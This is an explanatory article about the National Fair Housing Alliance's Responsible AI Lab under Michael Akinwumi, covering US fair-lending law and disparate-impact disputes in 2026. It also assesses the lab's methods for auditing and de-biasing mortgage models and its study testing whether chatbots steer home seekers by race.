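# Michael Akinwumi and the National Fair Housing Alliance's Responsible AI Lab

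## How a fair housing organisation came to have an AI lab

Michael Akinwumi is an applied mathematician who runs the Responsible AI Lab of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil-rights organisation in Washington, D.C. The lab's researchers and engineers audit the models that mortgage lenders use to approve and price loans. They have also tested whether chatbots point home seekers to different neighbourhoods based on race, and they press legislators and regulators for rules on AI in housing.

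NFHA, founded in 1988, is the trade association of more than 170 fair housing groups across the country, many of them local non-profits that take complaints from people who think a landlord, agent or lender turned them away illegally. It also investigates and sues in its own name, advises lenders on compliance and lobbies Congress. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints that local groups and the Department of Justice handled in 2025, more than 55 percent of them about disability. The full total is higher, because the count leaves out complaints to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which refused for the first time to provide its figures.

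### Two statutes and two kinds of discrimination

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status (in practice, having children) or national origin (HUD, 2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit, including car loans and small-business lending, so both laws apply to mortgages. Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. Lawyers call each characteristic on these lists a protected class. Only the Fair Housing Act's list includes disability, and only ECOA's includes age.

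Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when a loan officer quotes a Black applicant a higher rate than a white applicant with the same finances. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 680, and as a result approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants. The lender has applied the same rule to everyone, so there is no disparate treatment, and the gap in approval rates does not break the law by itself. The lender may answer that the cut-off serves a legitimate purpose, such as keeping defaults at 3 percent. The question is then whether another rule would serve that purpose with less harm. The lender might, for example, be able to count each applicant's record of paying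 rent alongside the score, approve 58 white and 50 Black applicants, and still see defaults of 3 percent. It would then have no good reason to keep the old cut-off, and a court could hold it liable for doing so.

The neutral rule in a modern lending model may be a formula with hundreds of inputs, and finding a better one requires a mathematician.

### From Facebook to the lab

NFHA worked on automated decisions long before it had engineers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, NFHA president Lisa Rice (2024) traced that work to 1988 and to early settlements with the insurers Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate.

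Rice describes a lawsuit against Facebook as the turning point. In 2018 NFHA and three local groups sued the company over an advertising system that let landlords and agents choose who saw their housing advertisements. They could exclude families with children, for example, and those families would never learn of it. Facebook settled in 2019 and moved housing, job and credit advertisements into a separate system without targeting by age, gender or postcode. Rice told the senators that the litigation had made it "even more clear" that technology was the new frontier of civil and human rights, and that NFHA had to lead there. NFHA repeats this account almost word for word on its web page for the lab, *Responsible AI Lab*. Both versions come from NFHA itself, some years after the events. The words "even more" fit the earlier history, since the case seems to have sharpened an interest that the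 organisation already had.

NFHA first set up a programme called the Tech Equity Initiative. In the plan it published as *Tech Equity Initiative*, it named five goals:

- developing ways to remove bias from automated systems
- making AI tools more transparent and explainable
- research on reducing bias
- policies for better oversight
- more diversity in the technology workforce

The work would have two phases. In the first, the team would build a tool for pricing mortgages by risk and use it to show that lenders could offer fair prices with either machine learning or logistic regression, an older statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In the second, it would build open-source tools and bring in regulators, companies and academics. NFHA hoped all of them would adopt its "gold standard" of algorithmic fairness.

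NFHA set numerical targets for these aims in its *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022). It cited an analysis by the news site The Markup, which found that lenders were 40 to 80 percent more likely to deny applicants of colour than comparable white applicants. NFHA wanted to reduce that to 10 to 20 percent. Black and Latino borrowers also paid 5.6 to 8.63 basis points more in interest on purchase loans (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and NFHA wanted to reduce that to less than 2. It set no date for either target. Both targets cover the whole American mortgage market, which a handful of engineers could change only by persuading lenders and regulators to act, so they are more useful for understanding the programme's purpose than for judging its staff.

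Akinwumi's staff were a data scientist, a data engineer, a cloud developer and two technology analysts. At the end of 2022 the group was as much NFHA's engineering department as a research lab, and much of what it had built had little to do with auditing lenders. Frontdoor, a web service, matched tenants with emergency rent assistance during the pandemic. More than 10,000 people used it, and about 667 obtained cash through it, $5,000 each on average. Another system extracted the text from hundreds of thousands of documents that NFHA had received in litigation. A third searched property websites for possible violations. A fourth loaded large public datasets into NFHA's own data store, including the records of mortgage applications that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA).

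By January 2024 Rice was describing a "Responsible AI division" with five workstreams, one of which was Tech Equity. NFHA has since renamed the division the Responsible AI Lab. Tech Equity still covers methods for giving people fair access to housing through automated systems. Privacy covers protecting consumers' data while leaving researchers enough of it to detect bias. These goals conflict, because nobody can measure a racial gap without knowing or estimating people's race. Explainability covers consumers' right to know the reasons for an automated decision, and Reliability covers testing whether a system is safe and valid for its use. The fifth workstream, Controllability, deals with when a human process should replace an automated one, for instance where the data are poor. In 2024 Rice called it Human-Centered Alternative Systems, and NFHA has since added AI governance to it. NFHA's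 staff now include an AI governance researcher, Hana Samad, who wrote the 2026 trends report with Akinwumi, Rice and others.

### Akinwumi's part in it

NFHA conceived the Tech Equity Initiative, then ran what it called "a very broad-based search" for someone to head it and chose Akinwumi. He has a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Alberta. According to his staff biography, NFHA's *Michael Akinwumi, PhD*, he previously led work on machine learning, recommender systems and "governance engineering" for financial technology, banking and insurance. He now audits those industries' models.

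The biography names no employers and gives no starting date. He was Chief Tech Equity Officer by 28 September 2021, when NFHA (2021) posted a television interview with him, and he still had that title in the 2022 statement. He then became Chief Responsible AI Officer, the title in the undated staff biography. By October 2026 NFHA listed him as Chief AI Officer and Head of the Responsible AI Lab. A later event biography, NFHA's *Dr. Michael Akinwumi*, says that he also advises AI companies and that, during a fellowship funded by the Rita Allen Foundation and hosted by Rutgers University, he drew up a framework for state AI policy and helped devise an index of state governments' readiness for AI.

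Akinwumi is responsible for only part of NFHA's work on AI. Rice testified to a House task force on AI in May 2021, months before the earliest dated record of him at NFHA, and she, not Akinwumi, appeared before the Senate in 2024. NFHA takes credit as an organisation for its leading part in a long response to federal regulators on AI in finance, which 44 groups signed in 2021. In the 2022 statement it credits Akinwumi by name with leading a comparison of software toolkits for reducing bias, and with starting an internship programme whose first three interns all joined the staff. He wrote the lab's framework for auditing algorithms with Rice and Snigdha Sharma, and he and Rice wrote a policy agenda for the Brookings Institution with Kareem Saleh and John Merrill of the company FairPlay-AI.

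### The legal ground in late 2026

Lenders have the most reason to want the lab's help if they can be held liable for their models' effects on protected groups, regardless of intent. The federal government is now trying to end that liability.

In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He argued in the executive order that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups fare differently, even if everyone had an equal chance, and so guarantees outcomes when the law should guarantee opportunity. This overstates the effect of a disparity under the legal test. In the example of the 680 cut-off, the gap led to an inquiry in which the lender could defend its rule.

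HUD then proposed, on 14 January 2026, to delete the disparate impact regulation it first issued in 2013. It cited the president's order and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. HUD reasoned that its regulation carries no special weight, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and that the courts should settle the matter. It did not argue that disparate impact claims are invalid, and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in the *Inclusive Communities* case, that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The law firm Nixon Peabody therefore told housing providers, in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. HUD took comments until 13 February and appears not to have issued a final rule since.

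The change to ECOA goes further and is final. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and the amendments took effect on 21 July. They remove disparate impact from the regulation and narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. They also bar for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have trouble getting loans.

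The CFPB relies mainly on the text of ECOA, which it says is best read as not authorising disparate-impact claims. It considered the wording settled and so saw no need to weigh the statute's purpose. A lender still breaks the law by deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The bureau also said it knew of no market in which, without the credit programmes, people would be "effectively denied credit" because of race or sex.

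NFHA sued on 27 May, together with the non-profit Rise Economy and two firms that sell fair-lending analysis, BLDS and SolasAI. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that ECOA bars discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case from which disparate impact derives. Regulation B had recognised the doctrine since 1977, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. NFHA also objects to the procedure, in which the CFPB received 64,000 comments and changed nothing, and argues that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully.

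The history helps NFHA more than the text does. The phrase from *Griggs* comes from the Court, not the employment statute, and ECOA has no equivalent of the Fair Housing Act's words "otherwise make unavailable", on which the Court relied in 2015. Writers at the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expect the case to reach the Supreme Court and think the majority may well side with the government. They also point out that NFHA did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule binds lenders in the meantime. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. A second challenge began on 29 October, when the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal district court in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

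NFHA says the rule directly harms the lab. It argues that lenders hire the lab, or use its testing platform FairLens, mainly to reduce their legal risk, and that without that risk the audit framework is effectively obsolete. A plaintiff must show injury to sue, so NFHA had an incentive to state the harm strongly. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. The loss is greater for car loans, credit cards and most business lending, which the Act does not cover.

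State law is the other support. On 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of New York and California, published the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They restated that disparate impact is unlawful and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. NFHA welcomed the guidance the same day in a statement by Smith (2026), *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. But the guidance creates no new rights or duties, and lenders are also challenging the states. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

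According to NFHA, the CFPB holds much the same view, that work to reduce disparate impact encourages disparate treatment. This objection bears more directly on the work of Akinwumi's team than any other. NFHA replies that its analyses do not lead anyone to treat similar applicants differently. Whether reducing disparate impact involves disparate treatment depends largely on the method. A lender that sets a credit score cut-off of 680 for white applicants and 640 for Black applicants reduces disparate impact through disparate treatment. A lender that counts rent payments for all applicants treats them under the same rule, but it chose that rule after looking at the results by race. The two sides disagree about this kind of choice.

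## Auditing lending models and choosing fairer ones

Akinwumi's team has published three methods for addressing bias in lending models. The first is a procedure for auditing a model from planning through daily use. In the second, distribution matching, developers train a model to give different racial groups similar scores. The third is a way to choose between different kinds of models. All three require someone to look at results by race, so critics could argue that using them to reduce disparate impact involves disparate treatment.

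### An audit in three stages

*Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma, 2022) sets out the audit framework, which is based on US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, a federal proposal on bias in AI and an industry standard for running data projects. Fair-lending analysts have often looked only at a model's inputs and outputs. Akinwumi and his co-authors want them to also examine the decisions surrounding the model, including whether to build it.

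Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates each mortgage applicant's chance of falling 60 days behind on payments. In the Purpose stage, the auditor asks whose interests the model serves and what it optimises, since a model that minimises defaults will favour different borrowers from one that maximises interest income. The auditor also asks how the bank will measure fairness, what cut-off score it will use and how that cut-off affects each group's approval rate. If nearly all the bank's past borrowers were white, its records may be a poor basis for predicting how other applicants will repay.

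The Process stage covers how the bank builds the model. The auditor checks whether the team is diverse and has training in fair-lending law, then examines the data. If rent records are missing for 10 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, how the bank fills the gaps will affect Black applicants more. The auditor then tests for inputs that act as proxies for race and asks for evidence that the bank chose the least discriminatory model that meets its needs. The auditor also compares the model's accuracy and fairness on the training data with its results on data the developers held back, and reads the model's explanations for applicants of every race in the top and bottom tenths of scores. The bank must also write down the model's limits, such as the kinds of loans it is unsuitable for.

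Monitoring begins once the bank uses the model. If the bank starts advertising to people with short credit histories, it will be using the model on applicants unlike those in the training data. The auditor measures such shifts, checks whether gaps between groups have grown, and advises the bank to retrain, patch or retire the model. The audit also includes a privacy check, because an outsider can sometimes work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

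When NFHA published the framework, Akinwumi said it would "drastically limit the capacity of models to harm consumers" if the industry embraced it (NFHA, 2022). The framework is a thorough checklist, but it sets no thresholds, such as how large a shift should trigger retraining or how much accuracy a bank should give up for a smaller disparity. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. It also includes no worked audit. The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that no less discriminatory model would do the job, which a bank cannot provide without some way of finding such models.

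### Training a model to match groups' scores

Distribution matching is one way to make lending models fairer. Merrill, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, which NFHA produced together with FairPlay AI, an algorithmic-fairness company in Los Angeles. FairPlay's data scientists built the models. NFHA obtained and cleaned the data and reviewed the models using its audit framework.

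A machine-learning model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what happened. Distribution matching adds a penalty for differences between groups' scores. Merrill and colleagues describe the loss in words, which amount to this formula:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × JS(Black, white) + λ₂ × JS(Hispanic, white) + λ₃ × JS(Native American, white) + λ₄ × JS(women, men)

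The prediction error is binary cross-entropy for loan approvals and mean squared error for loan pricing. Binary cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The λs set the weight of each penalty relative to accuracy. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each type of model.

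If Black and white applicants have identical distributions of scores, any cut-off will approve the same share of each group. In practice the distributions match only partly, because reducing prediction error conflicts with reducing the penalties. Developers need data on race during training, but race is not an input to the model, so two applicants with identical files get the same score whatever their race. That supports NFHA's claim that such work does not lead lenders to treat similar applicants differently.

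The researchers merged data from CoreLogic, a property-data company, with HMDA records. They used about 3.2 million loans made between 2010 and 2016, with credit scores and at least four years of payment history. The underwriting model predicted which borrowers would fall 60 days behind on payments within four years. Since the data contained no refused applications, the researchers treated the five-sixths of borrowers with the best model scores as approved and the rest as refused.

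They measured fairness in approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which divides a protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. For pricing they used the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average rates by the spread of rates.

| Models | Adverse impact ratio, ordinary → matched | Pricing gap, ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
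| US, non-linear | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.35 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.40 |
| Los Angeles, non-linear | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

The headline figure of 13 percent is the rise in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.75 to 0.85. A lender that approved 88 of 100 white applicants would approve 66 of 100 Black applicants at the lower ratio and about 75 at the higher one. But Merrill and colleagues rounded every ratio to the nearest 0.05, so the true rise could be from about 6 to 21 percent. The claim that accuracy did not suffer is better supported. They measured accuracy by how reliably a model ranks borrowers who fall behind as riskier than those who do not, and some of the fairer models matched the ordinary ones to two decimal places.

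FairPlay's chief executive, Kareem Saleh, went further in the press release, saying that lenders could raise approval rates for Black and Hispanic homebuyers by 5 to 13 percent "with no corresponding increase in risk" (NFHA, 2024). The study does not establish this. The ratio can rise because white approvals fall, and with total approvals fixed at five-sixths, approving one more borrower meant refusing another. A model can also rank borrowers equally well overall and still approve a set of borrowers who default more often.

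The 20 percent figure for pricing is a reduction in the gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) later described it as a 20 percent fall in borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants, which would be a far larger change. If white borrowers pay 4.0 percent on average and Black borrowers pay 4.3 percent, closing a fifth of the gap would lower the Black average to 4.24 percent, while cutting Black borrowers' costs by a fifth would lower it to 3.44 percent.

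Even the smaller claim is doubtful. Merrill and colleagues give the reduction as 20 percent in their summary and 15 percent in the body of the study, while their results list reductions from 0 to 50 percent. They calculated the 50 percent by dividing the fall from 0.30 to 0.20 by the new figure. Dividing by the old figure, as is usual, gives 33 percent. The pricing models also lacked the Treasury bond rate that lenders use to set mortgage rates, and the researchers found the models' behaviour hard to interpret.

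How the fairer underwriting model reached its scores matters for the legal argument. In the national non-linear model, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value together accounted for 78 percent of the output before matching and 65 percent after. The weight on whether the loan came through a wholesale channel rose from 0.9 to 6.4 percent, and that on the number of housing units in the property rose from almost nothing to 4.2 percent. The ordinary model only had to predict delinquency, while the matched model probably relied more on these two factors because they differ between racial groups and so helped to even out the scores. Merrill and colleagues regard the fairer model as a small variation on the ordinary one, but an opponent could say it uses proxies for race.

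### Many models, similar accuracy

Many different models can perform equally well on the same task, which computer scientists call "model multiplicity." For example, two models may each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly, but one makes most of its 20 mistakes by refusing women who would have repaid, while the other's mistakes are spread evenly between men and women. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second model.

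Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to look for a fairer model before using one with a disparate impact. In a disparate-impact case, the person suing usually has to propose an alternative but seldom has the data or skills to build one. The company has both, and already compares many candidate models during development. Black and colleagues cite the online lender Upstart, where an independent monitor found a model with less disparity that performed comparably. They concede that the improvement may be small, particularly when the original model makes few errors.

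Developers usually search for a fairer model by adjusting the settings of one kind of model. Samad and colleagues call this a vertical search and propose a horizontal one, in which a lender first compares different kinds of model. A horizontal search needs less computing power and expertise, so a small lender could manage it. The researchers adapted a method that Lee and Floridi published in 2021 and applied it to HMDA data, which cover both refused and approved applications. The data include the applicant's race and income, the loan amount and the lender's decision, but not credit scores or repayment records.

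Using records from 2021, they trained five kinds of model to predict whether a lender had refused an application:

- logistic regression
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an applicant by the five most similar cases
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions
- a random forest, which takes a vote among many such trees
- naive Bayes, which treats each fact about an applicant as independent of the others

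They then imagined a single lender that ranks applicants by predicted chance of repayment and lends until it reaches $1 billion. The expected value of its loans is

EV = P × R − (1 − P) × L

where P is the probability of repayment, R the amount repaid with interest and L the loss on a default. They set P to the model's accuracy. They also assumed that every approved loan is repaid, which removes the second term and leaves EV = P × R. They call the result a measure of financial inclusion and compare it with the share of Black applicants whom each model refuses.

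The random forest had the highest median accuracy, above 67 percent, and produced the highest loan value when race was not an input, but it also rejected a large share of Black applicants. Naive Bayes had the lowest median accuracy but rejected the smallest share of Black applicants when race was an input. Samad and colleagues suggest a compromise, such as the decision tree or k-nearest neighbours, for lenders that care about both returns and Black applicants' access to loans.

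The formula makes that choice look easier than it is. Suppose the $1 billion would bring back $1.5 billion if everyone repaid. A model with 67 percent accuracy then has an expected value of $1,005 million, and one with 60 percent accuracy has $900 million. But if a third of loans default, the lender loses money on them. Restoring the second term subtracts those losses and, if each default loses the whole principal, lowers the values to $675 million and $500 million. The gap between the models grows from $105 million to $175 million. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the chance of repayment, because it counts correct refusals as well as correct approvals.

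A deeper problem is that the records don't show whether borrowers defaulted. Samad and colleagues assume that everyone lenders refused in 2021 would have defaulted, so an accuracy of 67 percent means that the forest's predictions matched the lenders' decisions about two times in three. If those lenders turned away creditworthy Black applicants, a model that correctly approved them would be scored as less accurate. Naive Bayes may approve riskier applicants than the forest, or it may repeat less of the lenders' bias, and there is no way to tell which from HMDA data.

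The fairness measures are easy to misread because "denied" is the positive label. Equal opportunity usually compares how often creditworthy people in each group are approved. Here it compares how often the model denies people whom lenders denied, and a false positive is a denial of someone whom lenders approved. The random forest's false positive rates for white and Black applicants differ by 43 points, the widest gap of any model. Samad and colleagues write that white applicants have the lower rate and call this a disadvantage to them, but a lower rate of wrongful denials is an advantage. A lower rate for white applicants would also fit the forest's high denial rate for Black applicants. However, the stated sign convention implies that white applicants have the higher rate, so the direction of the gap remains unclear. Samad and colleagues also miscalculate "equal odds", which they define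 as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. That average is about 34 points for the forest, but they report 24.

A lender could not lawfully use the version of naive Bayes that refused the fewest people, because it takes race as an input. Without race, naive Bayes still refused fewer people than the forest, but it was less accurate. A less discriminatory alternative has to perform about as well as the model it replaces. The comparison therefore shows a trade-off between refusals and accuracy, but it does not show that any of the five models is a less discriminatory alternative to another.

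### When to stop searching, and what race-blind models miss

Lenders who doubt the value of such searches complain that they could go on for ever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. A developer trains the same kind of model repeatedly with different random choices, keeps the one with the smallest disparity, and stops when the expected gain from another attempt is worth less than its cost. The developer does not know that gain but can put a ceiling on it. After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

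1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Suppose the best model has a gap of 10 percentage points between groups' approval rates, so that no improvement can exceed 10 points. With α at 5 percent, the chance of improvement after 61 models is at most 11 percent, and the expected gain at most 1.1 points. After 501 models it is at most 0.18 points. The lender could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had searched long enough.

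The ceiling is cautious, and in tests on mortgage, income and employment data, the true gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. Disparities often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5, which supports the case for searching. The main exception was random forests trained on HMDA data, where choosing the one with the least disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5 percent. Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records, and they expect less variation in real lenders' much larger datasets. Their method could include a horizontal search, because it lets the developer pick a different kind of model at random each time, provided every candidate is accurate enough to use.

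*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) raises a harder problem for the lab. It uses repayment records, which HMDA data lack, for 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent, against 8.3 percent for men. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs, without race or gender. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers therefore seem to have paid less than their risk implied, and women more.

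Adding race and gender corrected these errors, but it would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. In the study by Samad and colleagues, however, models that included race often refused fewer Black applicants. The loans and methods differ, but the conflicting results are a reason not to draw conclusions about race-aware lending without data on defaults.

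The finding also matters for distribution matching. If two groups default at different rates, no score can have the same distribution in both and also estimate risk correctly in both. Matching the scores would understate the risk of the group that defaults more. Merrill and colleagues had the delinquency records to check for this but did not report doing so. Coots and colleagues studied a single lender of personal loans and inferred race from names, so mortgages may turn out differently. Until someone tests this, a lender cannot know whether distribution matching corrects a bias or underprices risk.

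### The rules the lab wants

In their 2021 policy agenda, Akinwumi and his co-authors asked the federal financial agencies to set clear expectations for fair-lending tests, give clearer guidance on the search for less discriminatory alternatives, and broaden their guidance on model risk. They also wanted guidance on models from outside suppliers and better data for research (NFHA).

The CFPB went partway towards this. In a 2024 report that Samad and colleagues quote, it told lenders that robust testing should include searching for less discriminatory algorithms and adopting them. In late 2025 Samad and colleagues were still asking for guidance on how deep a search should go and which fairness measures suit which products. The CFPB's 2026 rule then removed lenders' main reason for such searches outside housing. Samad and colleagues also want lenders to record the models they considered and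 why they chose one, which lenders can do without waiting for a regulator.

A 2025 essay from the lab, *AI Governance: Overcoming Policy Barriers to Fairness and Privacy*, discusses the protected-class data that all this work requires. Mortgage lenders report applicants' race under HMDA, but for other loans the law generally forbids lenders to collect it, so they have to estimate it from details such as names. The essay calls for a framework that combines technical safeguards with strong oversight, so that lenders can use protected-class data responsibly to find and reduce bias. Distribution matching can work with estimates, since it needs only the probability that an applicant belongs to a group. But Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can understate racial gaps considerably, so a lender that relies on them could miss a disparity in its own audit.

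## Testing whether chatbots steer home seekers by race

Steering means directing home seekers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a protected characteristic. Suppose a white couple and a Black couple have the same budget, but an estate agent shows each couple houses in a different part of the city. Neither couple sees the other's list, so neither knows of a reason to complain.

Fair housing groups detect racial steering through paired testing. Two similar testers of different races visit the same agent, ask for the same kind of home and write down what the agent suggests. *Sorting or Steering* (Christensen and Timmins, 2018) notes that such tests have found evidence of discrimination by human agents. The method suits chatbots well because a researcher can send the same request many times and change only the word for the buyer's race, while human testers never match perfectly.

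In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues at MIT sent 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes to OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompts covered the ten largest US cities where minorities together make up most of the population, and varied the home seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and pointed minority home seekers towards neighbourhoods with less opportunity. When a prompt gave no race, the recommendations most resembled those for white people, which the researchers call "default whiteness".

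### Seven models in four cities

In June 2026, Akinwumi and three colleagues at the lab extended the MIT test in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 2 on New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. They told each model to act as a local estate agent and suggest five zip codes to a buyer moving from out of state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race.

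The prompts came in three levels of detail:

- race only
- race and a preference
- race, a preference and an instruction to infer the buyer's likely priorities and use them

Each home seeker had one of four sets of preferences. One family wanted a house with a garage and a yard, and another wanted good schools, parks, safety and a sense of community. Some buyers had a fixed budget and wanted to live within 30 minutes' drive of downtown, and others wanted nightlife, shops and public transport.

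The preferences produce nine versions of the prompt, with one at the race-only level and four at each of the other two levels. Using each version with four identities in four cities gives 144 combinations. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, producing 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 across all models.

### What a correlation of 0.90 means

Samad and colleagues calculated how often a model recommended each zip code to buyers of a given race, then compared that with the share of residents of the same race. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

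ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of zip codes. To find d, rank the zip codes by their share of residents of that race, rank them again by how often the model recommended them, and take the difference between each zip code's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

The highest correlation in the study is Mistral's 0.90 for Black buyers in Los Angeles, from prompts that gave only race. The p-value of 0.002 implies that Mistral named only about eight different zip codes in its 20 answers. If the two rankings of those eight differed only in that first and second were swapped, third and fourth were swapped, and so on, every d would be 1, Σd² would be 8, and ρ would be 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. Mistral therefore recommended a zip code more often the more Black residents it had, with only small exceptions.

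The correlation does not reflect the size of the differences, so it would be the same whether the Black share of those eight zip codes ran from 5 to 12 percent or from 5 to 80 percent.

### Where the models sent buyers

The clearest case of steering was in Chicago, where families asked for good schools, parks and safety. GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side. Many of these rank low on an opportunity index that the researchers built from seven census measures, including income, unemployment and home ownership. White families, Hispanic families and families whose race wasn't stated made the same request and mostly got zip codes on the North Side, where the index is generally higher. This was a full paired test because the requests differed only in the stated race.

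In Houston, the direction of the correlation often reversed. Claude tended to recommend zip codes with more Black residents to Black buyers when the prompt gave only their race (a correlation of 0.55), but when the prompt included a preference, Llama (−0.24) and Grok (−0.41) tended to recommend zip codes with fewer. For Hispanic buyers, every significant correlation was negative. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have disrupted the link between race and location there, but they did not test this.

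The researchers hoped that asking a model to infer a buyer's priorities first might reduce steering, but the effect was uneven. Claude's correlation between Black buyers and Black areas fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. In Houston, no significant correlation remained, but models then sent both Black and Hispanic buyers towards whiter zip codes. Asking a model to guess what a buyer wants is a questionable remedy, since the model already guesses from race.

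### Does more context mean more steering?

Samad and colleagues write that adding a preference typically increased the number of models that steered. Their appendix lists each significant correlation, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time, but doesn't total them. By count, there are 63 out of a possible 252 (three races, four cities, three levels of prompt and seven models). The model favoured zip codes with more residents of the buyer's own race in 50 of them and zip codes with fewer in the other 13.

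| Buyer | Race only: towards / away from own group | With a preference | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 / 0 | 6 / 2 | 5 / 0 |
| Hispanic | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 4 |
| White | 6 / 0 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 0 |
| All | 17 / 1 | 17 / 8 | 16 / 4 |

If the recommendations were unrelated to a zip code's racial makeup, about 13 of the 252 tests would still be significant by chance, roughly six in each direction. Instead, 50 were significant in the direction of the buyer's own group. Neighbouring zip codes tend to resemble each other, which makes chance correlations more common than the standard test assumes, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Of the 13 significant results away from the buyer's own group, nine come from Houston, where chance would produce one or two.

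The claim about context has weaker support. The number of significant results rises from 18 to 25 when the prompt includes a preference, then falls to 20 when the model also infers priorities. The entire increase comes from results that show steering away from the buyer's own group. In Los Angeles, the count falls from seven to four, then rises to six.

Even the rise to 25 may be partly due to sample size. Samad and colleagues give one correlation per model for each level of prompt, so they seem to have pooled the four preferences. Each correlation would then use 80 answers instead of 20, usually with more zip codes, and weaker correlations can reach significance in a larger sample. Consistent with this, the median strength of the significant correlations is about 0.58 for prompts with race only and 0.42 for prompts with a preference.

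A positive correlation is also not always evidence of steering. Adding a preference raised the number of results that leaned towards the buyer's own group from six to ten for white buyers, but lowered it from five to one for Hispanic buyers. Wishes such as a yard or good schools may simply pull recommendations towards whiter areas for everybody. Because the researchers calculated each group's correlation separately, a model that sends all buyers to white areas will show a strong correlation for white buyers without treating anyone differently. The results for Black buyers are harder to explain this way, because they go against any general pull towards white areas. Those results and the Chicago comparison are the study's best evidence of steering.

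### Newer models and subtler cues

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Samad and colleagues also switched off internet access, which many chatbots now use to search for homes. They used zip codes because the data were available, although one zip code can contain very different neighbourhoods. They stated the buyer's race outright, whereas a chatbot more often infers it from hints or stored information about the user.

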